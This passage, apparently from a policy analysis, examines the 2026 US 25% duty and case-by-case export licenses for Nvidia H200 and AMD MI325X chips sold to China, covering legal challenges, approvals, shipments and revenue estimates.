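- TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. The H200 falls here.
- TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second. This window is for AMD's MI325X.

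Most chips for use in the United States are exempt from the duty. The proclamation exempts imports for data centers, repairs, research and development, startups, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector, and the commerce secretary can add other uses. The data center exemption covers only facilities with more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work, but those facilities account for most of the spending. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, found that importers paid little or none of the duty on $143.2 billion of computer processing units that entered the country in the first half of 2026.

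Importers must claim any exemption when the goods arrive. The government did not say what proof they need, according to the law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, though in similar cases customs officials require documents showing how the goods are actually used. The accounting firm EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) advised companies to keep such records and to separate exempt stock from the rest.

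The stated reason for the tariff is that the United States depends too much on foreign chips and fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs. Yet the tariff exempts nearly all the chips Americans use and applies to chips that are about to be exported. White & Case concludes that its purpose is to collect the 25% Trump had announced. Cassidy Levy says this would be a novel use of Section 232, and its legality is disputed.

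The BIS rule makes the 25% duty apply to H200s bound for China. TSMC makes the H200's logic die in Taiwan, and without the rule Nvidia would have no reason to send these chips through the United States. The rule requires Nvidia to export them from the United States after testing them there, so they first enter the country as imports. Because their final use is in China, none of the exemptions for US uses applies.

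US customs law normally allows drawback, a refund of duties on imported goods that are later exported. The proclamation rules out drawback for this duty because every chip it targets is later exported, and refunds would leave almost no revenue.

Foreign trade zones are another common way to avoid duty. Companies can store goods in these supervised sites and export them again without paying, because tariff law treats the zones as outside US customs territory. BIS requires the laboratory to test chips inside customs territory, so the chips it tests cannot stay in a zone. The untested chips in the batch might still avoid the duty if they went straight from a zone to China, because the proclamation charges goods from a zone when they enter the US market.

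White & Case also notes that the special provisions in chapter 98 of the tariff schedule remain available. Some of these allow goods in temporarily without duty, including goods brought in for testing. It is uncertain whether customs officials would accept H200s on those terms. An exporter that used either route to avoid the duty would also risk being denied its next license, since BIS decides each application case by case.

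### One H200 from Taiwan to a Chinese buyer

Suppose a Chinese cloud company agrees to pay Nvidia an illustrative $30,000 for one H200. Nvidia applies to BIS with its certifications and gets a license. The chip is made in Taiwan and flown to the United States, where the importer declares it as subject to the duty and pays 25% of its customs value. A laboratory tests a sample from the batch, Nvidia sends the results to BIS, and the chip leaves for China. The Treasury keeps the duty. Beijing must also allow the import. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that this requirement delayed the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, until August 2026.

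The duty depends on the chip's customs value. US law normally starts from the price in the sale that brings the goods to the United States. The value would be $30,000 if customs officials used the Chinese company's purchase, but the chip in that sale goes to China. The sale that brings it to the United States might be an earlier one, such as a manufacturer's sale to Nvidia, whose price would leave out most of Nvidia's profit. The table shows three possible values.

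| Customs value | Duty at 25% | Duty as a share of the $30,000 price | Nvidia's revenue after duty, if the price stays at $30,000 | Price at which Nvidia would still keep $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 (the sale price) | $7,500 | 25% | $22,500 | $40,000 |
| $20,000 | $5,000 | about 17% | $25,000 | $35,000 |
| $10,000 | $2,500 | about 8% | $27,500 | $32,500 |

In the first row, the customs value rises with the price. To keep $30,000, Nvidia would have to charge $40,000, because the 25% duty on $40,000 is $10,000. Passing on the whole duty would raise the buyer's price by a third. In the other two rows, the customs value comes from an earlier sale, so it stays the same when Nvidia raises its price.

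The duty equals a quarter of the sale price, Trump's "25%", only in the first row. A 15% share of revenue, as in the H20 deal, would be $4,500 on this chip. The duty raises less than that if the customs value is below $18,000, or 60% of the sale price. The duty also covers equipment containing an H200, so on a complete server it would apparently apply to the full value of the machine, including parts that would be duty-free if imported separately.

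The importer pays the duty, but the chip price determines how Nvidia and the buyer split the cost. If licenses allow fewer chips than Chinese companies want, Nvidia can already charge as much as they will pay. It then has little room to raise the price, and the duty comes out of its profit. Good alternatives, such as Huawei chips or rented chips abroad, would also make a price increase risky. Nvidia could pass on more of the cost if it had been selling for less than buyers were willing to pay.

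Some evidence suggests that it could. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cites a Chinese university's purchasing record from October 2026 that lists two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or roughly $60,000. But this was a single purchase during a shortage, and resellers may have taken much of the price. Huang's wish for a lower rate suggests that he expected Nvidia to bear at least part of the duty.

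### Chips that can get a license without owing the duty

Covington calls the performance limits in the two measures "similar, but not identical." The license rule sets only upper limits, while the duty applies only to chips within two performance ranges. A chip too slow for either range can therefore qualify for case-by-case review without being subject to the duty.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Below the license ceilings? | Inside a duty window? |
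|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,400 | 4,000 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | about 3,350 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,800 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia B300 | about 54,000 | 8,000 | No | No |

The MI325X is near the lower limit of its TPP window, which starts just above 20,800. The White House fact sheet lists it among the chips subject to the duty, so its exact TPP is presumably slightly above the rounded figure.

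The H20 is below both license ceilings and outside both duty windows, but it would probably fail the other conditions. Nvidia designed it for China, and if no US customers have bought it, the 50% cap would allow no exports to China. BIS says the rule is for chips that were on sale in the United States when it was published, which would stop Nvidia from designing a new chip for China just below the duty windows. The rule may not cover the H20. Covington describes it as applying to chips on the control list, and the H20 needs a license only because of the April 2025 notice to Nvidia. Any further H20 sales would therefore depend on separate licenses, and the new duty would not replace the 15% that Nvidia refused to pay.

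The H100 fits the gap better, because only its slower memory keeps it out of the first duty window. US companies have bought it in large numbers, so the cap would leave room for exports. If BIS approved a sale of H100s to a Chinese company that could accept the slower memory, for instance because it wanted chips mainly for training, nobody would owe the 25% duty.

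## Whether the government may charge for an export license

Critics raise three legal objections to the chip payments: ECRA forbids fees for export license applications, the import law behind the 25% duty may not cover chips that only pass through the United States, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) gives arguments for and against the legality of the 25% duty and treats all three questions as open. In *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, Vivian Dong (2026) calls both the duty and the earlier 15% share illegal, but says only that the payments "may" be unconstitutional as export taxes. Dong is a former litigator who works for Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology and wants companies and states to sue.

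### The ban on license fees

Under ECRA, "no fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of an export license application (U.S. Code, *Title 50—War and National Defense*).

The Export Control Reform Act prohibits fees for export licenses. The 15% share of H20 revenue looks very much like such a fee, since Trump described it as what he wanted in return for the licenses. The Bureau of Industry and Security could not have relied on its general powers to charge it because, as the bureau notes in its January 2026 rule, the act lets it take other necessary actions only if they are "not otherwise prohibited by law."

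The government's best defense is that it never charged the 15%. The licenses reportedly did not list the payment as a condition, and Nvidia sold some H20s while refusing to pay. A request that a company can turn down without losing its license is arguably not a charge. Still, officials made the request around the time they were deciding on the licenses, and the ban on charging for licenses would achieve little if officials could avoid it by calling the payment voluntary.

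The 25% duty is a harder case because customs officials collect it under a different law, when the chip enters the United States. Dong argues that the government has only moved the payment from the licensing office to customs. The wording of the ban gives this argument some support. The ban does not name BIS or any other agency, and the Congressional Research Service thinks "in connection with" could cover a fee that the government imposes under another statute. The duty and the license rule also took effect on the same day, and together they carried out the bargain Trump had announced in December.

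Defenders can answer that the duty and the license do not always go together. An importer could owe the duty on an H200 that stays in the United States, if its use there fits none of the exemptions, and a chip made in the United States could go to China under a license without anyone owing the duty. The ban could also be read to cover only charges for submitting, processing or considering an application, which would not include the duty because an exporter whose application fails owes nothing. But the government could then process every application for free and charge whatever it liked for each approval, which is hard to reconcile with the purpose of a ban on fees.

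The Congressional Research Service found no court decision that interprets the fee ban. A challenger would have trouble getting a court to consider the question, because ECRA exempts BIS from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which people usually sue federal agencies. According to Dong, courts will still hear a claim that an agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a "clear and mandatory" prohibition. Plaintiffs in two earlier cases against BIS could not point to such a prohibition. Dong believes the fee ban meets the test, and for the 15% share that seems right. The customs duty is less certain, because if it takes a long argument to show that the duty is really a license fee, a judge may decide that the violation is not plain.

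### What Section 232 allows

Section 232 lets the president "adjust the imports" of an article if the commerce secretary finds that it is entering the country in quantities or circumstances that threaten national security. In 1976 the Supreme Court upheld license fees on imported oil under this power, concluding from the law's text and history that the president could impose both fees and duties. The ruling concerned fees for import licenses, so it does not conflict with ECRA's ban on fees for export licenses.

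The Supreme Court confirmed that reading in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), even as it struck down different tariffs that Trump had imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). That 1977 law lets the president "regulate" imports in an emergency, and six justices held that a power to regulate does not include a power to tax. They contrasted IEEPA with Section 232, which refers to "duties" and gives the president much wider discretion. A challenger can now hardly argue that Section 232 never allows tariffs, so the dispute is over whether this duty adjusts imports.

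The exemptions are the main reason to doubt the duty's legal justification. A duty could reduce dependence on foreign chips by making them more expensive for American buyers, but this one exempts nearly all of those buyers and applies mainly to chips on their way to China. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the government may be "adjusting imports to impose tariffs," when the law allows it only to impose tariffs to adjust imports.

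The proclamation published in the Federal Register defines the threat as AI chip imports that do not help build up the US technology supply chain. That definition covers chips bound for China but not those for large American data centers. It is hard to explain, though, how an H200 that spends a few days at a US testing laboratory makes the country more dependent on foreign factories. If such imports were a threat, the government could end them by letting exporters test the chips in Taiwan.

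Supporters can also point out that the duty rewards domestic production, because Nvidia could avoid it by making its chips for China in the United States. But this incentive is narrow, since the exemptions remove it for the much larger number of chips that Americans buy. The government may have a stronger case if it asks a court to consider its whole plan. The proclamation describes the narrow duty as a first phase, to be followed once trade talks end by broader chip tariffs, with relief for companies that invest in US production. Those tariffs would address dependence more directly, but they are separate measures, and the president has promised only to consider them.

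In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service was unsure whether the duty would apply to any chips for domestic use. Hsiao found that importers have paid little or none of it, which partly answers the question and weakens the claim that the duty works as a general import measure. A few buyers may still have paid it.

*Learning Resources* also gives challengers some support. Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by two other justices, wrote that Congress delegates its tariff powers "in explicit terms, and subject to strict limits." One of Section 232's limits is the required finding about imports, which would do little to limit the president if he could then impose a duty unrelated to it. But Roberts relied heavily on the size of the IEEPA tariffs, which the government expected to cut the deficit by $4 trillion. Even if Nvidia shipped 580,000 H200s to China, about as many as the Commerce Department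 has approved, the duty at an illustrative customs value of $30,000 each would be about $4.4 billion, roughly a thousandth as much. A court is less likely to require unusually clear permission from Congress for a measure of that size.

Judges have traditionally deferred to presidents on Section 232, but the Congressional Research Service notes that a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, may have weakened that deference. A judge who interprets "adjust the imports" independently would need an explanation of how the duty changes imports for the better, and the government has not given a convincing one.

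The 15% share lacked even Section 232 as a legal basis. Dong argues that it was a tax, which only Congress can impose, and relies on *National Cable Television Association v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court distinguished fees that cover the cost of a service from charges that raise general revenue. *Learning Resources*, decided about three weeks after Dong's article appeared, strengthens this argument. The government conceded in that case that the president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime. It also could not name any statute in which a power to regulate, the kind of power BIS has over exports, includes a power to tax.

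### The ban on taxing exports

The Constitution's Export Clause provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported ..." Congress can amend ECRA or Section 232, but it cannot authorize a charge that this clause forbids.

The Supreme Court has applied the clause to more than taxes on the goods themselves. It struck down a tax on export bills of lading, the documents carriers issue for cargo. Every shipment needs one, so taxing the document burdens the export just as taxing the cargo would. It also twice rejected taxes on marine insurance for export shipments. In one of those cases, *Thames & Mersey*, it called the insurance "an integral part of the exportation," as Dong recounts.

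Companies that export must still pay ordinary taxes. The Court upheld an income tax on a business that mainly sold abroad, because the tax applied to corporate income in general. The Court's test permits a general tax if it is not imposed on goods "in course of exportation" or because they are intended for export.

The government may also charge exporters a user fee for a service it provides, but the amount must roughly match the exporter's use of that service. In *Trafigura Trading LLC v. United States*, a federal appeals court asked whether the charge depended on the quantity or value of the exports and how closely it was connected to government services. A flat fee for inspecting a container would have a good chance of qualifying as a user fee, while a percentage of the cargo's value would not.

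The 15% share of H20 revenue would fail most of these tests. It applied only to sales to China, so it was not a general tax, and it rose with revenue regardless of what the licenses cost BIS to process. But the Export Clause may not apply, because it protects articles "exported from any State," and some cases suggest that it covers only goods leaving American soil. Nvidia's H20s went from Taiwan to China without passing through the United States. Dong notes that the Supreme Court has not squarely decided the question. The Export Clause is therefore the weakest objection to the 15% share. ECRA and the lack of any authorizing statute posed more obvious problems.

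The license rule helps the challengers' case against the 25% duty, because it requires H200s to be shipped to China from the United States. The government would answer that the duty applies to the import, before the export. It would add, as it might under ECRA, that the duty and the licenses do not cover exactly the same chips. For example, the duty might apply to an H200 that never leaves the country because it is for a private data center below the 100-megawatt threshold, if no other exemption applied.

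However, two identical H200s can arrive from Taiwan on the same flight and be charged differently under the proclamation. An importer owes nothing on a chip for a large American data center but 25% on one for a licensed Chinese buyer. The only relevant difference is where the chip will be used, so the 25% looks like a charge on goods because of their intended exportation. Collecting the money at arrival makes little difference, since BIS has made the import a required step in the export. The proclamation also rules out drawback, the usual refund on re-exported goods, which makes the charge look even more like one on exports.

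The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration does not appear to have defended the duty as a user fee. That defense would be hard to make. A private laboratory carries out the required test, so the main government service is license review. Reviewing an application for 10,000 H200s probably costs BIS little more than reviewing one for 100, but at a customs value of $30,000 a chip, the duty would be $75 million on the larger order and $750,000 on the smaller one.

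The Export Clause is probably the most serious threat to the duty. Under the text of the exemptions, liability depends largely on whether the chip will be used in the United States, so a challenger would not need to prove what Trump intended. The government's best chance is that a court will accept the import tariff label because a few domestic buyers could owe the duty. But Dong quotes the Supreme Court's position that a tax's "practical operation" matters more than its label. Although *Learning Resources* does not settle the question, the majority considered the ban on taxing exports so clear that it used the ban to interpret IEEPA. IEEPA covers both imports and exports, so if "regulate" included taxing, part of the law would be unconstitutional.

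### Who could bring a case

These arguments matter only if someone can raise them in court. A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means showing a concrete injury that the challenged action caused and that a ruling would remedy.

The companies that pay the duty could show an injury most easily, but they have little reason to sue. If a court struck down the duty, the government could respond by refusing their next licenses. Nvidia would risk its access to Chinese buyers to recover a quarter or less of each sale. When Nvidia refused to pay the 15%, it did not need a court's help because no law required the payment.

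Dong therefore looks for plaintiffs elsewhere in the AI industry and among the states. The table lists the main candidates and the most obvious difficulty for each.

| Possible plaintiff | Claimed injury | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chip companies, such as Huawei and Cambricon | Lost sales to Nvidia and AMD | The license causes the loss, and striking down the duty could make Nvidia's chips cheaper |
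| Cloud companies, such as Amazon and Oracle | Chinese customers buy chips instead of renting computing power | They must show that a ruling would stop the licenses |
| AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic | Stronger Chinese competitors | They must show that a ruling would stop the licenses |
| US buyers of Nvidia chips | Delays and higher prices | Exporters must certify that sales to China delay no US orders |
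| Apple, Qualcomm and other TSMC customers | Less factory capacity for their own chips | They must show that H200 production displaced their orders |
| Chinese buyers, such as Alibaba and ByteDance | Higher prices because of the duty | They would rather pay than endanger the licenses |
| States that tax Nvidia's profits | Lower tax revenue | They must show that Nvidia bears the cost |

Most of the companies would be complaining about the licenses, but their legal arguments are about the payment. Dong connects the two through Trump's statements, which suggest that he would not have allowed the sales without the money. The H20 episode makes this harder to prove, because the administration announced that it would allow those sales before the payment was publicly mentioned, and Nvidia later made some of them without paying. If a judge concluded that BIS would have licensed the H200 for free,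 a ruling against the duty would not help Nvidia's rivals and could even leave Huawei worse off.

A US chip buyer with a late order might have a good claim, but under the license rule, the exporter has certified that its sales to China will not cause delays. The buyer would have to show that the certification was wrong, using production and delivery records that Nvidia holds.

Chinese buyers and US states could complain about the charge itself. Dong's argument for the states starts from the way most of them tax companies that operate across the country:

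State tax = state rate × company net income × (sales in the state ÷ sales everywhere)

Nvidia had warned that it might be unable to pass the 15% share on to customers. Suppose it absorbs $1 billion in duty, and a state taxes profits at 8% and accounts for 10% of the company's sales. The state would lose 8% × $1 billion × 10%, or $8 million, and a loss of specific tax revenue can be enough for standing. The government would reply that without the deal Nvidia would sell no H200s in China, so the state is better off with the sales and the duty than with neither. The state would answer that the proper comparison is with a lawful license, which is free. The court would then have to guess whether BIS would have granted one.

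States are willing to sue over tariffs. Twelve states and five small businesses won the case that the Supreme Court decided together with *Learning Resources*. In August 2026, 25 states, including Nvidia's home state of California, sued over new tariffs on goods from 60 trading partners, according to Xinhua's *25 U.S. states sue Trump administration over Section 301 tariffs* (2026). That suit concerns a different trade law, and it challenges duties on almost all US imports, which hurt a state's residents far more visibly than a charge on chips for China.

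Any challenger would also have to choose the right court. The Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources* that suits arising from changes to the tariff schedule belong exclusively to the Court of International Trade. The two small businesses that had sued elsewhere had their case dismissed, although the justices agreed with them about IEEPA. The proclamation put the chip duty into the tariff schedule, so a challenge to the duty would almost certainly have to start in the trade court. A claim about the 15% share, which was never in the schedule, would probably belong in an ordinary federal court.

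### The Delaware suit and its limits

Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware state court on January 14, 2026, the day Trump signed the proclamation. *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China* (Montgomery, 2026) reported that they alleged possible conflicts of interest and unlawful agreements to pay the Commerce Department a percentage of sales to China. Their claim rests on ECRA's fee ban, but they asked only for company records, so even a complete victory would leave the duty in place.

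Shareholders often use records to prepare a later suit against a company's directors, but such a suit would be difficult here. Nvidia's general counsel has since testified that the company refused to pay the 15%, which undercuts the claim that it made an unlawful agreement over the H20. If shareholders sued over the duty, the directors could say that they were obeying a presidential proclamation and had regained access to a very large market.

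A similar dispute at Intel has gone further. An Intel investor sued in March 2026 over the company's sale of a 10% stake to the government, seeking money for alleged breaches of duty by its leaders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US* (2026). The investor also named the Commerce Department as a defendant. If a court lets that part of the case proceed, Nvidia's shareholders may be able to name the government as a defendant too.

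Customers have begun to challenge export restrictions as well. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that a company called Legion had asked a court to set aside a Commerce Department directive that cut off its Canadian developers' access to frontier AI. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. But a company waiting for an Nvidia shipment would have to prove a much longer chain of cause and effect than Legion, which could point to an immediate loss from the order itself.

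The Delaware suit appears to be the only case so far that directly concerns the chip payments. The Congressional Research Service observes that if no suitable plaintiff comes forward, the practical limits on such deals will depend on how Congress responds.

### What would change if the duty fell

A ruling against the duty would stop the government from collecting it and could require the Treasury to refund past payments. Refunds normally go to the importer. If Nvidia had raised its prices to cover the duty, it could be refunded money that Chinese buyers had in effect paid.

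The licenses would probably survive. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its rule under ECRA, not Section 232, and the rule does not mention the 25%. Exporters would still have to file the nine certifications, stay within the 50% cap and send the chips through the United States for testing. BIS could keep those terms and license the H200 for free. It could also refuse new applications, or restore the presumption of denial without advance notice. The outcome would depend on whether the administration wanted the sales for their own sake or mainly for the money.

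A competitor might also ask a court to cancel the licenses themselves, arguing that BIS granted them in return for an illegal fee. Canceling them could reduce only future shipments of chips to China. The court would also have to accept the disputed link between the payment and the licenses, and interfere much more in a national security decision than it would by striking down a duty.

If a court struck down the duty, the government's next options would depend on the grounds of the ruling. If the duty failed under Section 232, the president could order a new investigation to seek findings that better fit the duty, or Congress could authorize the charge directly. If it failed under ECRA, Congress could repeal or narrow the fee ban. Neither the president nor Congress could revive a duty that violated the Export Clause. Routing the H200 through the United States allowed the government to tax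 it as an import but also made it an American export. The government might still be able to charge for chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China, since the clause may not apply to them.

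## What the 2026 licenses delivered: approvals, shipments and money

If a court ordered refunds of the 25% duty, the Treasury would have fairly little to repay, because few of the chips that BIS licensed in 2026 reached China. Nvidia and AMD asked to sell 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs to Chinese companies, and by May BIS had approved about a quarter of them. Nvidia had probably sold about 100,000 by late October, and it stopped shipping in November.

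### What BIS approved

ECRA lets a congressional committee publish license records when secrecy would harm the national interest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, chaired by Brian Mast, used that power on November 19, 2026. Its *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls the release the most detailed disclosure in the law's history. BIS had approved 879,868 chips across 21 applications as of May 11, according to an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Applicants had requested 3,444,160 chips, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), so BIS approved 25.5% of them.

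The table shows the approvals listed in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), with subsidiaries counted under their parent companies.

| Buyer | Nvidia H200 | AMD MI325X | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – | 75,000 |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 | 75,000 |
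| Baidu | 43,000 | – | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 | – | 4,000 |
| Other buyers (by subtraction) | 307,868 | – | 307,868 |
| Total | 579,868 | 300,000 | 879,868 |

The last two rows assume that AMD had no approvals beyond the four listed. That seems right, because it leaves 579,868 H200s, which matches the "nearly 580,000" that reporters were still using in December. So the December figure probably dates from May and leaves out any later licenses. There may well have been some, since *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that the group of licensed buyers was growing.

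AMD's chips account for about a third of the total but about 40% of the theoretical computing power, because the MI325X has a higher TPP. But AMD may have more trouble using its approvals. Under the 50% cap, it could send 300,000 MI325Xs to China only after shipping at least 600,000 to US customers, and it sells far fewer AI chips than Nvidia.

Seven of the approvals were for exactly 75,000 chips. Nvidia had asked to sell Tencent 445,000 H200s, according to J News Network, and got permission for 75,000. AMD was allowed to sell as many chips to DiDi, a ride-hailing company, as Nvidia was to Alibaba, one of China's largest cloud companies. BIS seems to have applied a standard limit for each buyer and supplier, which would explain why companies that applied through both Nvidia and AMD were approved for twice as many. Such a limit holds down the total number of chips, but it does not show that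 BIS looked closely at what each buyer would do with them.

There is disagreement over how careful BIS was. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, thought BIS had plainly not approved everything, since it allowed only about one chip in four, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said BIS seemed to have approved the licenses "with little scrutiny." Both could be right if BIS strictly limited the number of chips but was lenient about who could buy them.

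Four of the buyers, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, are on the Pentagon's list of companies it says have ties to the Chinese military. Together they received approval for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. McGuire called this share "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had carried out a serious security review. But Inquisitr notes that some buyers were added to the list only after BIS had approved their licenses, and the January rule does not disqualify listed companies. Still, if the Pentagon was preparing to list a company while BIS was licensing tens of thousands of chips to it, the two agencies were either not sharing information or not agreeing on what it meant.

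The committee also found that exporters rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application, which they had an obvious reason to do. In some of its applications, Nvidia named firms that the committee suspects of being fronts for smugglers.

### From approval to delivery

In the May table, BIS marked the licenses "Approved, not shipped." Some of the chips shipped later, after a long delay. Nvidia filed its Tencent application on December 19, 2025, eleven days after Trump announced the sales and almost a month before BIS published the rule. By mid-March BIS had issued a first license. According to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia's H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (2026), Senator Warren and Representative Meeks reviewed the license and warned that it endangered national security, but confidentiality rules prevented them from explaining why.

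In mid-July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that deliveries to China had begun but were very limited, according to *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), from the Chinese business magazine Caixin. Nvidia's results are consistent with his statement. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reports that H200s for China made up less than 1% of the company's $89 billion in data center revenue for the quarter that ended on July 26. That puts the sales below about $0.9 billion.

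According to James, ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, when Beijing granted import licenses. The July shipments may have gone to other buyers, or Nvidia may have counted chips as sold before they were cleared to enter the mainland. Some H200s were apparently still held up in Hong Kong in the autumn.

James also reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. This is hard to reconcile with the US presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centers in third countries. The chips could go to Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China, or to Macau, but neither has much room for large data centers. So a buyer could hold a US license for 75,000 chips and have nowhere practical to put most of them. BIS may have allowed other routes, since Broadband Breakfast describes the approvals as covering re-exports and transfers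 as well as exports. James put the allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, more than the 75,000 per supplier in the BIS table.

Sales picked up in the following quarter, which ended on October 25. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips in China, Caixin reported. Hopper is the chip generation that includes the H200. Nvidia did not need to lower its price much to find buyers, if the roughly $60,000 a card that a Chinese university paid in October is any guide, but large customers presumably paid less. The number of chips depends heavily on the price:

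| Average price | Chips in $2.4 billion of sales | Chips if the previous quarter added $0.9 billion | Share of approved H200s, both quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 120,000 | 165,000 | 28% |
| $30,000 | 80,000 | 110,000 | 19% |
| $60,000 | 40,000 | 55,000 | 9% |

The figures in all three rows are well below the 579,868 H200s that BIS had approved. It is not known how many chips AMD delivered. AMD responded to the committee's release by saying that it complies with export controls.

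On November 17 Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said the company would no longer ship licensed Hopper chips to China. She had also just become interim chief executive, after Huang resigned days earlier amid allegations about his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that gives Chinese firms remote access to Nvidia chips. Caixin describes the new management as noticeably more cautious about China, and the board set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls.

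The government had not withdrawn the licenses, as the headline *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) indicates. On November 20, Treasury Secretary Bessent said no further restrictions on the older chips were necessary. The halt was therefore Nvidia's decision, and the company could reverse it as long as the licenses remained valid.

Nvidia's forecasts are a poor guide to whether it will. For the quarter to January 2027, it expects revenue of $130 billion and assumes no data center computing sales in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). But Nvidia made the same assumption in August about the previous quarter, and then sold $2.4 billion there. The August assumption meant only that the company was unsure of the sales. Kress's statement is better evidence that China sales in the January quarter will be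 close to zero.

### Sales in China and sales to Chinese companies

Nvidia reports a much larger revenue figure for China, which can make the licensed sales look bigger than they were. In its quarterly report to July 26, Nvidia recorded $7.88 billion of revenue from customers headquartered in China and Hong Kong. For the next quarter, Inquisitr puts their share at about 9.5% of the $115.8 billion in total revenue that Nvidia reported, or about $11 billion.

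| Quarter ending | Revenue from customers headquartered in China and Hong Kong | Licensed Hopper sales in China |
|---|---|---|
| July 26, 2026 | $7.88 billion | under $0.9 billion |
| October 25, 2026 | about $11 billion | $2.4 billion |

The two columns measure different things. Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where its direct customer has its headquarters, and warns that the chips may go somewhere else. The first column therefore includes sales to a Chinese computer maker that sells its finished machines in Europe, and to a Chinese distributor of graphics cards for video games. Revenue from H200s that a Chinese internet company gets through a Taiwanese server maker would count toward Taiwan, whose customers brought in $27 billion in the July quarter.

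For this reason, subtracting one column from the other gives only a rough estimate of Nvidia's other business with Chinese companies, though that business was clearly several times as large as the licensed sales. The larger figure would include sales to Chinese customers for data centers abroad and many products unrelated to AI, so it doesn't show that AI chips were reaching the mainland by other routes.

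The licensed sales were about 2% of Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter. Rasgon called them "a rounding error" next to the size of the market. They mattered more to the Hopper line, which Nvidia has largely replaced with newer chips. A year earlier, Hopper brought in only about $2 billion worldwide in the quarter, according to a summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call by the software company VectorShift. The sales to China gave Nvidia a new market for Hopper when American customers mostly wanted Blackwell.

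### How much the duty could have raised

A 25% duty on $2.4 billion in sales is $600 million if the customs value equals the sale price, $400 million if it is two thirds of that price, and $200 million if it is one third. The July quarter could add at most about $220 million, also at the full sale price. The government could therefore have earned at most a little over $800 million on Nvidia's H200 sales through October.

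There seems to be no public figure for what the Treasury collected. Hsiao found that importers of computer processors paid little or none of the duty in the first half of 2026, but H200 exports had barely begun by then, so the finding is not much help for later months. Receipts could also differ from sales. If Nvidia had H200s in the United States awaiting shipment to China when it stopped deliveries, the importer would already have owed the duty on chips that brought in no Chinese revenue.

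The table compares these sales with the number of chips companies asked to sell and the number BIS approved. It values every chip, including AMD's, at the illustrative $30,000 from the earlier example and assumes the duty applies to the full price.

| Stage | Chips | Value | Duty at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested, Nvidia and AMD | 3,444,160 | about $103 billion | about $26 billion |
| Approved, Nvidia and AMD | 879,868 | about $26 billion | about $6.6 billion |
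| Approved, Nvidia only | 579,868 | about $17 billion | about $4.3 billion |
| Sold by Nvidia through October 2026 | 80,000 to 110,000 | $2.4 to $3.3 billion | $0.6 to $0.8 billion |

The value of the requests is close to Huang's estimate of the Chinese market's worth to Nvidia, about $100 billion a year. A 25 percent duty on that amount would raise about $25 billion a year. If sales had continued at $2.4 billion a quarter, the duty would have raised at most $2.4 billion a year, about a tenth as much.

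Huang's estimate is not a fair forecast of the duty because it describes what Nvidia might sell in China if it could. Demand for Nvidia's newest chips must account for much of that, and the H200 license program never covered them. His estimates have also changed a lot. In November 2025 he put the opportunity at about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift. Both times, he wanted Washington to let Nvidia sell in China, which gave him a reason to make the lost market sound large.

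Forecasts for the H20 were also too high. In August 2025, Nvidia thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in a quarter if political problems went away, Fortune reported. The government's 15% share would have been $300 million to $750 million. Sales in that quarter were about $50 million. Nvidia reached the lower end of its range a year later, with a much better chip.

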